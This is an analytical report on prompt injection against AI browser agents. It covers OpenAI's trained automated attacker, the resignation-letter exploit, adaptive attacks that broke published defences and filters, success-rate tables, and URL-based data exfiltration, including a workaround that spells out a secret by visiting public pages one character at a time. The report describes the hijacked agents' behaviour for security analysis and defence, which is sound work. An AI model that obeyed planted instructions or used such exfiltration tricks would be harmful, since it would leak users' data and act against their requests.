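In this version the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whenever the defender loses. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) takes this approach with a tool-using agent. The defender's reward combines safety and usefulness, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against the zero-sum assumption because the two sides' goals differ but are not perfectly opposed. For example, an injection might freeze the agent halfway through a grocery order. The user gets no groceries,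 but a thief who wanted the user's tax documents gets nothing either. A zero-sum attacker earns a reward for this and may learn to cause such breakdowns instead of thefts. In GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues score the two sides separately, checking whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished its original task.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that if both players in the zero-sum game reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker could use it, and the defender could then do better by answering that prompt safely, so the two would not be at an equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

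Real training only approximates the game. *MAGIC* (2026) trains chat models in alternating steps, freezing the attacker while the defender improves and then updating the attacker. It also mixes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests into the training data so that the defender does not learn to refuse everything. OpenAI wrote that it continuously trained updated agents against its "best automated attacker", but did not say whether it then retrained the attacker against each new agent.

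### The resignation letter

OpenAI published one exploit that the automated attacker had found. In it, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with text that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, such an injection can sit below the email's signature, where a reader is unlikely to look.

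Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. According to Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas*, the agent in the demonstration then opens the latest unread email, which is the malicious one. It treats the planted text as authoritative and sends the resignation, and it never writes the out-of-office reply.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the example hypothetical, and OpenAI reported no real victim. But OpenAI presented it as an exploit that worked against its own agent, so it is stronger evidence than the tax-document scenario, which the company offered only as an illustration.

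Unlike the tax-document theft, this attack sends no private data to a stranger. The letter goes from the user to the user's own employer, so a filter that looks for outgoing stolen data would not have caught it. The user's request was also fairly narrow, and the agent came across the malicious email while doing ordinary work on it. A rule in code that let the agent email only addresses the user had typed would have stopped the letter.

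OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask the user for confirmation before sending an email, but OpenAI does not mention this step in its written account. Either the agent did not ask or OpenAI left the step out. If the agent did not ask, the planted text defeated both the model's resistance to outside instructions and its training to check with the user.

After the update, the agent recognised the injection in the same scenario and asked the user how to proceed. This response is sensible because it stops the harmful action and tells the user that someone has tried to interfere. The result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new attack, because OpenAI had already used this exploit to harden the defences. The update combined a retrained model with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI did not say which of the two enabled the agent to detect the injection.

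Wallace and colleagues later used a more demanding test. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding from training. Results on attacks that a model has never seen are much better evidence that it has learned something general.

### From discovery to a new checkpoint

In October, Stuckey had promised systems that would identify attack campaigns and block them quickly. The December post describes a "proactive rapid response loop", in which OpenAI also looks for attacks before anyone uses them. When the automated attacker finds a new class of successful injection, OpenAI can respond with changes to the model and to the systems around it.

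OpenAI uses adversarial training to make the model itself more resistant. It trains updated versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, so that the agent learns to ignore planted instructions and keep to the user's request. This produces a new *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights, and OpenAI had already rolled one out to all Atlas users when it published the post. OpenAI described this as "burning in" robustness. Because the resistance is in the weights, users do not have to install a filter or change a setting.

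OpenAI said the traces can also reveal weaknesses in its monitoring, the safety instructions it places in the model's input, and its system-level safeguards. For instance, if a trace showed that the agent sent an email without asking, the company could enforce the confirmation in code. OpenAI did not say which changes of this kind it had made.

The loop can also start from a real attack. OpenAI looks for attacks across its user base, and it can reproduce the techniques it observes internally and use them to improve its defences. Wallace and colleagues explain that collections of attacks from human testers and real incidents are small, and that models quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A trained attacker can generate far more examples.

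The loop partly answers Bargury's October complaint that blocking one more prompt is no defence. Training against many variants may teach the agent to resist a family of attacks, while a filter for a single wording cannot. The benefit depends on how much the attacks differ. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. An agent trained against such an attacker would learn to resist that class but might remain vulnerable to others, like the agent in the example above with failure rates of 2% and 60%. Training against many different defenders made the attackers more varied. In its December post, OpenAI does not say whether its attacker faced one version of the Atlas agent or several.

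### How the design compares with published attackers

In the following months, several research groups published attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The attackers differ mainly in what they can observe, what they are rewarded for and whether the target also learns.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) builds an attack one token at a time and receives a reward only after the text is complete and a victim agent has run. The tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark for injection attacks on agents that use tools. One part of the reward is for the agent carrying out the injected action, and the other is for it also completing the user's task. An outsider can often check the first, for example by seeing whether an email arrived. The second is harder to observe, and the paper treats observing it as realistic mainly when attackers practise in their own environment or a developer tests its own model. Completing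 the user's task matters because a user who gets the expected result has less reason to suspect anything. OpenAI's resignation exploit would do poorly on this part, since the user would soon notice the missing out-of-office reply.

Hashmi and colleagues designed their reward to avoid crediting the attacker for mistakes the agent would make anyway. Their web agent, a model with about 4 billion parameters, completed only 74.89% of test tasks with no attacker present. The researchers first record successful clean runs, which contain no injection, then replay each one up to a chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. If three of four clean runs succeeded and the injection makes two of those three fail, the attacker earns 2/3, minus a penalty for repeating similar injections. This reward counts any failure of the user's task, whereas OpenAI wanted its attacker to cause specific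 harmful actions.

Hashmi and colleagues trained the agent and its attacker in turns, inside a model that predicts what web pages will look like after each action. Training raised the agent's task completion rate from 48.07% to 57.48% under attack from the three adversaries it had trained against. Against Kimi K3, a frontier model that was not used in training and could insert one injection per task, the rate rose from 23.00% to 30.72%. These figures come from a simulated web with another model as the judge, and the 4-billion-parameter agent is much weaker than the one in Atlas. Even so, the much lower completion rate against Kimi K3 suggests that a company that tests its agent mainly against its own attacker may overestimate how well the agent resists others.

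GPT-Red is the closest published relative of the December system. It too tries attacks on the defender through a tool, reads the resulting trace and revises before submitting. Sometimes it also sees how probable the defender found each token. Its training adds several things that OpenAI did not describe in December:

- **Many opponents.** GPT-Red trains against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time, a method known as self-play.
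- **A limit on what it may touch.** The attacker can change one tool result or a small set of unprivileged files. Code and language models check each attack, and an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
- **A wide range of settings.** These include web pages, email and calendar services, coding tasks and screenshots of a computer, for which Wallace and colleagues cite Atlas as an example.

The limit on what GPT-Red can change prevents reward hacking, a common failure in reinforcement learning in which a model earns reward in a way that would not work in reality. An attacker that could rewrite the user's own request would always succeed, and its attacks would be useless for training the defender. Even with this limit, GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message, which a stranger sending an email would not. If the December attacker had the same knowledge, it could tailor an injection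 to the user's task more easily than a real attacker could.

Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play with training against attackers that do not learn. On tests of direct injection, where the attacker types into the conversation, defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

| System | Target | What the attacker learns from | Does the target train too? |
|---|---|---|---|
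| OpenAI, December 2025 | Atlas browser agent | Full trace of reasoning and actions; reward details unpublished | Yes, against the attacks found |
| *PISmith* | Language model with an injection defence | Success or failure | No |
| *Learning to Inject* | Tool-using agents | Whether the injected action ran and the user's task finished | No |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Small web agent in a simulated web | Whether a run that had succeeded now fails | Yes, in turns |
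| *AgentSafeEvo* | Tool-using agent | Negative of the defender's average reward | Yes, jointly |
| Wallace and colleagues | Many GPT models | Trace, often with token probabilities; reward for valid attacks that succeed | Yes, at the same time |

OpenAI has not said whether the December attacker was an early version of GPT-Red. The GPT-Red paper says OpenAI began using precursors of GPT-Red in training with GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), says this began with GPT-5.3. Neither lists the Atlas attacker as a precursor.

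### What OpenAI left out, and what it conceded

The December post explains the method clearly but gives almost none of the information an outsider would need to judge the results. It omits the following:

- **Success rates.** OpenAI did not say how often the attacker defeated the old agent, or how often it defeated the new one.
- **Compute.** The post describes the reinforcement learning as "high-compute" and gives no quantity. For GPT-Red, OpenAI at least offered a comparison, with a total roughly similar to the reinforcement learning behind its recent GPT-5 models.
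- **The number of attacks.** Readers learn of one exploit and "a new class" of injections. They do not learn how many attacks the system found or how different they were from one another.
- **Reward design.** OpenAI did not explain how it scored partial success, or whether it penalised injections that a real attacker could not have planted.
- **Outside replication.** The company released neither the attacker nor the simulator, and it cited no independent test of either.

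OpenAI had a good reason to keep the attacker private, since the model's purpose is to produce working attacks. OpenAI gave that reason explicitly for GPT-Red in July. But it can publish figures without releasing the model, and the GPT-Red paper reports many of those missing from the December post.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about the limits of the approach, writing that "the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". Such a guarantee would mean that no injection could make the agent act against its user. Adversarial training cannot provide one because it only lowers the probability that an injection succeeds.

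Headlines focused on OpenAI's other statement, that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI also repeated its November comparison with online scams. CyberScoop noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month. OpenAI remained optimistic that its response loop could keep reducing real-world risk and make attacks more expensive.

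A search that finds nothing cannot prove an agent safe, because a stronger attacker may succeed where the first one failed. GPT-Red did so seven months later, when it found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5-series models, including those OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors.

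## How researchers judged the December method, and what measurements show

Security researchers who commented on the December post mostly agreed with OpenAI that prompt injection would not go away. They disagreed about how much a trained attacker helps and whether people should use a browser agent in the meantime. OpenAI had given no success rates for Atlas, so its critics had to base their arguments on how such agents work. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have since published enough figures to check some of those arguments.

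### Objections to relying on training

Rami McCarthy, a security researcher at the cloud security company Wiz, told TechCrunch that one can weigh an AI system's risk as its autonomy multiplied by its access. A chatbot that only answers questions has little of either. A browser agent in a signed-in session has so much access that even moderate autonomy makes it risky. McCarthy called reinforcement learning only part of the answer. In his terms, this training changes neither factor, since a hardened agent can still open the same mailbox and press the same buttons. Logged-out mode reduces access, and confirmations reduce autonomy when the agent asks for them.

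McCarthy's rule of thumb covers the harm an agent could do after a successful attack. It leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed, which is the one quantity OpenAI's method tries to lower. A fuller estimate would multiply the two.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, collected two more judgments the day after the post. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, worried that companies were retrofitting very security-sensitive consumer software with a technology that is "probabilistic, opaque, and easy to steer in subtle ways". He accepted that red-teaming and automated searches catch obvious failures, but said they "don't change the underlying dynamic". An ordinary browser treats web content as untrusted and only displays it, while an agentic browser lets that content shape what it does. Eriksen wanted much clearer limits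 on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. Until then, he thought it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Chalhoub, who had predicted in October that nobody would solve the problem, gave the same reason more sharply, saying that injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its warning on 8 December, two weeks before OpenAI's post. In it, David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He based this on an older security idea, the *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using those privileges on their behalf. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C argued that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no reliable way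 to tell whose request it is carrying out.

His practical conclusions go further than OpenAI's. He said developers should assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should put most of their effort into code that limits those tools. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also told buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His worry came from the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when websites everywhere already depended on SQL databases, and developers adopted better defaults only after a decade of break-ins.

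OpenAI and David C largely agreed on whether the problem could be solved but focused their efforts differently. OpenAI mentioned system-level safeguards in its December post but devoted most of the post to the attacker and the retrained model.

### Who has to be careful

Zenity Labs, the research group at Bargury's company, gave the method more credit than he had given Stuckey's list in October. It called the reinforcement learning and simulations impressive and the response loop "the right direction", but it also made two objections.

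One objection was that red-teaming and reinforcement learning "only cover what has already been seen", so they will always miss new phrasings, new workflows and new multi-step attacks. This is too strong a description of what OpenAI built, since the company reported that its automated attacker had found strategies its human testers had missed. But a weaker form of the objection is hard to dismiss, because the agent learns from the attacks that OpenAI's own attacker finds. In December, nobody outside the company could tell how far the resulting resistance extended to other people's attacks.

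Zenity also objected to the advice at the end of the December post, which largely repeated November's advice on logged-in access, confirmations and broad instructions. Zenity thought each recommendation was sensible, but that together they moved the burden onto users, most of whom have never heard of prompt injection.

Researchers were most critical of the confirmation requests. When Zenity tested Atlas, the agent sometimes asked before opening a link embedded in a page and sometimes didn't, as one would expect if the behavior comes from training rather than code. Zenity had also watched people use Cursor, an AI coding tool, and found that after enough interruptions they accept every request by reflex. Its most serious point was that an attacker who influences the agent also influences the question the user sees. In the tax-document attack, a hijacked agent might ask, "Shall I send the summary?",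 and forward the documents once the user agrees. Zenity did not demonstrate this. It presented its own attacks on Atlas the following summer.

Zenity suggested using a narrow prompt that limits the agent to reading and summarising emails from one named sender, without replying, clicking links or doing anything else. An agent that obeyed would never open the attacker's email. But few people want to write such detailed instructions every time they ask for help with their inbox, and the protection still depends on the model following them. Zenity added that a vague request is risky even without an attacker, because the agent relies on the emails to decide what is "needed" and may treat a colleague's complaint as a task.

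OpenAI later measured how much asking the user for confirmation helps, though in tests without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's new flagship model, describes tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to ask the user. With the policy, the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the relevant tests instead of 38.0%. Astra's rate was lower to begin with and fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of tests without it and 4.5% with it. So asking the user prevents many of a careless model's mistakes, particularly with money. The results are less encouraging about leaks, and they don't show how well the policy works when a web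 page tells the agent not to ask.

### Raising the attacker's costs

OpenAI's best answer is that it never promised a guarantee. It wrote in December that its cycle of finding and fixing attacks could make them "increasingly difficult and costly", which would reduce the harm people suffer.

An example with invented dollar amounts shows when the argument holds. Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 finding an injection that works, sends it to 10,000 agents and gains $500 from each one it hijacks. If 3.77% of the attempts succeed, the attacker takes in about $188,500 and makes a profit. If 0.21% succeed, the attacker takes in $10,500 and loses money. Those percentages are the rates OpenAI has published for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own injection tests. Rapid response also helps. If OpenAI notices the campaign after 1,000 messages, the attacker recovers less than $19,000 even at the higher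 rate.

The same calculation gives a different result for a valuable target. Suppose an attacker has fifteen tries at one accountant whose agent can release a $5 million payment. At 0.21% per try, the chance of at least one success is about 3%, so the attack is worth roughly $155,000 on average. OpenAI's argument therefore works for mass fraud but is much weaker for attackers who choose their victims. OpenAI meant Atlas for people exposed to either kind of attack, since it also sold agent mode to businesses.

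An OpenAI spokesperson declined to tell TechCrunch whether the December update had measurably reduced successful injections. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, also reported that the company had not shared whether recent updates had lowered the chance of a successful attack in the real world. This may be because real-world attacks are rare and hard to count. But OpenAI could still have shown whether the update made attacks harder by reporting how often its own attacker beat the old agent and the new one.

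### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested published defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence. The paper came out in October, two months before OpenAI's post, and the team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They criticised the usual practice of testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose optimiser that nobody has adjusted to that defence.

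The researchers took twelve recent defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. They had four to choose from:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. Nasr and colleagues found this unreliable on language models.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model learns to write attacks from the scores they earn, much as OpenAI's attacker does.
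- **Search.** A program keeps the most promising attacks from each round and has a language model write variations on them.
- **People.** More than 500 participants took part in an online competition.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero.

Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should follow, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These defenses let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, but the search attack got past both more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent treats the check as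 part of fulfilling that request.

Filters did little better. The search attack got past three commercial or open detectors more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. A typical successful text claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. It doesn't look hostile, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem either. This matters for Stuckey's defence in depth, whose value depends on the layers making different mistakes.

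A cleverer defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still takes the same actions, they must have come from the tool output, so MELON flags an attack. Attackers who knew nothing of the design beat it 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when attackers who had read the MELON paper added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore their instructions.

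The result closest to the Atlas dispute concerns MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks to resist them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, compared with 96% for adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues, however, draw a distinction that partly favours OpenAI. In earlier work on image classifiers, training on attacks prepared in advance failed quickly, and only training that optimised the attacks as it went along gave real robustness. OpenAI's December loop, which trains updated agents against its best current attacker, is much nearer to the second kind. Nasr and colleagues add that even then the robustness covers only the space of attacks used in the optimisation, so a narrower form of Zenity's objection still applies.

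Their study also can't settle OpenAI's claim about costs. They deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They did not test Atlas or any other browser agent. But they warned that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the way encryption is, and that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

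In a subset of the 2025 tests, people collectively broke every scenario while the search attack broke 69%, and the researchers concluded that companies could not yet rely on automated attackers alone. But in July 2026, OpenAI reported that its later attacker, GPT-Red, found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier red-teaming contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI had not used those scenarios to train GPT-Red. The two studies used different tests and different people, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the newer result supports OpenAI's December bet that a trained model can find attacks that people miss. GPT-Red also worked on a real system about which it had incomplete information. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), it got an AI agent that ran a vending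 machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

### The published success rates

OpenAI's system cards have reported prompt injection figures for successive models, most recently in September 2026, but the figures don't form a single series because the company changed its tests. Recent models score so well on two earlier tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", that the results no longer show any difference between them, so OpenAI dropped both tests.

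In July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent model, without its other safeguards, failed to resist 5% of planted instructions in the visual browser and 33% of attempts to steal data that the model first had to fetch.

The attacks on GPT-5.6, whose card OpenAI updated on 3 August 2026, came from GPT-Red. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text. Indirect attacks, the kind that threatens a browser agent, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol. Against its sister models, they succeeded 3.32% of the time (Terra) and 2.94% (Luna). Some techniques can do better than these averages. Fake Chain-of-Thought, which had worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, still worked in up to 10% of attempts against Sol. Judging by its name, the technique seems to use text that imitates the model's private reasoning, which would fit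 Ye and colleagues' finding that models trust the style of a passage over its label.

A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in the same family of tests, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded about one-eighteenth as often against Astra. But OpenAI had trained Astra with an extension of the GPT-Red method, so the test used the same sort of attacker that Astra had trained against.

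The same card includes an outside check by Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools and runs contests in breaking AI agents. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks from its early 2026 contests on both models, in tasks that covered coding, tool use and computer operation. It estimated the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts at a scenario would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. Attacks written by outsiders were therefore three to four times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Astra. This is a solid improvement and good evidence that the training carries over to outside attacks, although much less completely than OpenAI's own test implies. The contestants had not aimed their attacks at Astra, and an attacker who could revise them would presumably succeed more often.

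Another experiment in the card is in effect a prompt injection test, although OpenAI lists it under communication between agents. The agent had a browsing task and could reach an imitation message board, where OpenAI had planted posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the set-up to provoke bad behaviour. Among runs in which the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52%, and Astra did so in none. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September, did so in 11%. In another of OpenAI's tests, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.77%.

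Anthropic published figures for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, broken down by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card of 5 February 2026 reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. In a graphical interface, which the model operates by looking at a screen as a browser agent does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The large difference between the two settings is a good reason not to apply a model's headline rate to a browser.

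For Atlas itself the only independent rate is the one from Wang and colleagues, 99 leaks in 150 runs.

| Date | System | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model alone | OpenAI's fixed set, planted instructions in the visual browser | 5% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, model alone | OpenAI's fixed set, theft of data the agent must fetch | 33% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Anthropic's test, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
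| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Anthropic's test, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Mid-2026 | Atlas running GPT-5.5 | Instructions that Wang and colleagues planted on imitation sites | 66% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Written by OpenAI's GPT-Red, per attempt | 3.77% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Written by OpenAI's GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.21% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's fixed set, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
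| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's fixed set, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The rows differ too much to compare directly. Only the last two pairs test two models on the same attacks, and the newer model does better in both. TechRepublic also points out that rates like OpenAI's describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability that a real user suffers a breach. Most real attackers put in less effort than GPT-Red, though a few are more patient.

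### What a low rate means after a hundred tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance. This is the arithmetic behind Willison's remark that 99% is a failing grade. At Sol's 3.77%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 98%. At Astra's 0.21%, it is 19%, and an even chance takes about 330 tries.

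Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the formula's estimate too high or too low. The estimate is too high when an attacker keeps trying variations on one task, because some tasks are harder to hijack than others. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, the average rate is still 1%, but after a hundred tries the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of tasks, and no number of tries will raise that above 50%. Whenever tasks differ like this and the attacker doesn't learn, the formula gives an upper limit.

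In Anthropic's figures, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts that an attacker reaches 78.6% by the eighth attempt and near certainty long before the 200th. The measured rate reached 78.6% only at 200 attempts, so attacks must have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. Applying the formula in reverse to the 200-attempt figure gives a success rate of under 0.8% for a single try, when the true rate was more than twenty times higher.

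Conversely, the formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from failures, because each try is then more likely to succeed than the last. The average success rate over a fixed list of attacks is then a poor guide to the rate the attacker will eventually reach, which is why MetaSecAlign's 2% rose to 96%. OpenAI's per-attempt rates are more trustworthy than MetaSecAlign's 2% because a capable attacker wrote the attacks, but they are still averages over attempts, not the success rate of an attacker who has settled on the best attack.

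If an attacker sends one email to 10,000 people whose agents each have a 0.21% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is 21, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But every agent runs the same model and reads the same text, so most such emails would probably have no victims and an occasional one would have hundreds. This would help OpenAI in one way, because hundreds of identical thefts are easier to notice than 21 scattered ones.

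The defender can also change the odds between tries. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works, and the failures may reveal the attempt. OpenAI said in November that it watches for people who use its platform to develop injections, so an attacker who practises against Atlas or ChatGPT risks losing the account before the hundredth try. Practising on an open-weight model avoids that risk, but the attacker then doesn't know whether the finished text will work on OpenAI's models.

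## January to June 2026: from resisting injections to limiting their damage

In November 2025, OpenAI promised a report on how it detects when an AI's communication with the internet would carry information out of a user's conversation. It published a post and a paper on this on 28 January 2026, five weeks after its post on the automated attacker. Adversarial training makes the agent less likely to obey a planted instruction, while the safeguard described in January is meant to keep the user's data from leaving if the agent obeys anyway. By June, OpenAI had also released a setting that turns off the features most useful for stealing data, put warning labels on risky features, and explained why it was designing agents to limit the damage from successful injections.

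### How a link carries private data out

When someone opens a link, the website receives the requested address, or URL, and websites commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a planted instruction that sends the model to an address on the attacker's site ending in "data=" and something private, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. Once the agent loads the address, the attacker can read the private value in the log, even if the page does not exist.

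The user may never notice, because an agent can load a URL in the background to fetch an embedded image or preview a link. The model also does not have to write anything sensitive in the chat.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the weblog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI about an attack of this kind in early 2023. He recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that the company had little interest in fixing it. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, blocked image loading that May. OpenAI added a first check, called url_safe, in December 2023. Rehberger found ways around it and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps did not use it. OpenAI strengthened the protection around August 2025, so the January post mostly explained a defence that was running before Atlas came out.

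### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI gave two reasons for not relying on a list of reputable websites that the agent may open as a defence. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI checks the exact address instead:

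1. A crawler records the addresses of public web pages, as a search engine's would. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address on its own, OpenAI compares that address with the crawler's records.
3. If the address matches one in the records, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If there is no match, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning states that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation, and it displays the address.

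Rehberger understands that there is one exception, for addresses the user has typed into the chat.

To steal a user's home address, an attacker would need the agent to build a URL containing it. The crawler will almost certainly never have seen that URL, because nobody has published such a page. Scrambling or encoding the address does not help the attacker, because the check does not rely on recognising private data. It does not rely on the agent's judgment either. The check works as a deterministic control if OpenAI blocks the request, but if OpenAI shows a warning instead, the user decides.

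OpenAI claimed only that this check stops the agent from *quietly* leaking the user's data through the URL itself. A page that passes may still contain false information or an injection.

### What the check lets through

Rehberger described one way around the check in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in the paper. The attacker publishes an ordinary page for each letter and digit and waits for the crawler to record all 36. An injection then has the agent spell out a secret by visiting the page for each of its characters in order. Every address is public, so every visit passes the check, and the attacker reads the secret from the sequence of visits.

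The attacker learns from each visit which of 36 pages the agent chose, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 36). A ten-character code takes ten visits. Rehberger points out that an attacker could use thousands of pages instead, and with 4,096 each visit would reveal 12 bits. He suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, though he accepts that some data would still leak.

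This attack is much harder to carry out than the original because the agent has to follow odd instructions over many steps and can refuse at any of them. Rehberger wrote that the new protections were a significant improvement but did not solve the problem.

He was also concerned that some developers at OpenAI might not know about the check and so build features without it. Something similar had already happened with ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web and a user's connected accounts to write reports. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Radware reported that a single email could make Deep Research send personal data from a Gmail inbox to an attacker. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI's url_safe feature restricted where images in the user's chat window could come from, but the researchers observed no comparable restriction on addresses that Deep Research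 opened itself. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August. It later wrote that the check covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, as well as searches and navigation in Deep Research.

### Lockdown Mode

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits or turns off ChatGPT features that an attacker could use to extract data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting's intended users as a small group, such as executives or security teams at prominent organisations, and says that most people do not need it. OpenAI at first offered the setting only on plans for organisations such as companies and schools, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

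OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page that the company has continued to update, lists these limits:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies stored earlier.
- Agent mode and Deep Research are off.
- ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary responses or fetch them from the web.
- Users cannot let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
- ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, though users can still upload their own.
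- On personal accounts, OpenAI blocks live access to outside services, and actions that change something in a connected app, where these conflict with the setting's protections.

Cached browsing defeats the link attack because the attacker's server never receives a request. The agent may still obey the injection and request an address containing the user's data, but that request stays inside the network OpenAI controls. The alphabet trick also fails because the attacker cannot see which stored pages the agent opened. However, cached browsing may leave users with outdated or missing search results.

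With Lockdown Mode on, a hostile instruction injected through a cached page or an uploaded file still reaches the model and can make its answer wrong. Such an instruction could make ChatGPT recommend a particular apartment, for example, because that attack needs no outgoing request. The setting does not change network access in Codex, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

Connected apps are another gap because Lockdown Mode does not switch off all of them in workspaces that an organisation manages. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing write actions whose results an attacker might be able to see, such as a comment on a document that outsiders can open, even in an app they trust. It considers read actions in trusted apps less likely to send data to an attacker, but warns that they can still retrieve the data an attacker wants to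 steal.

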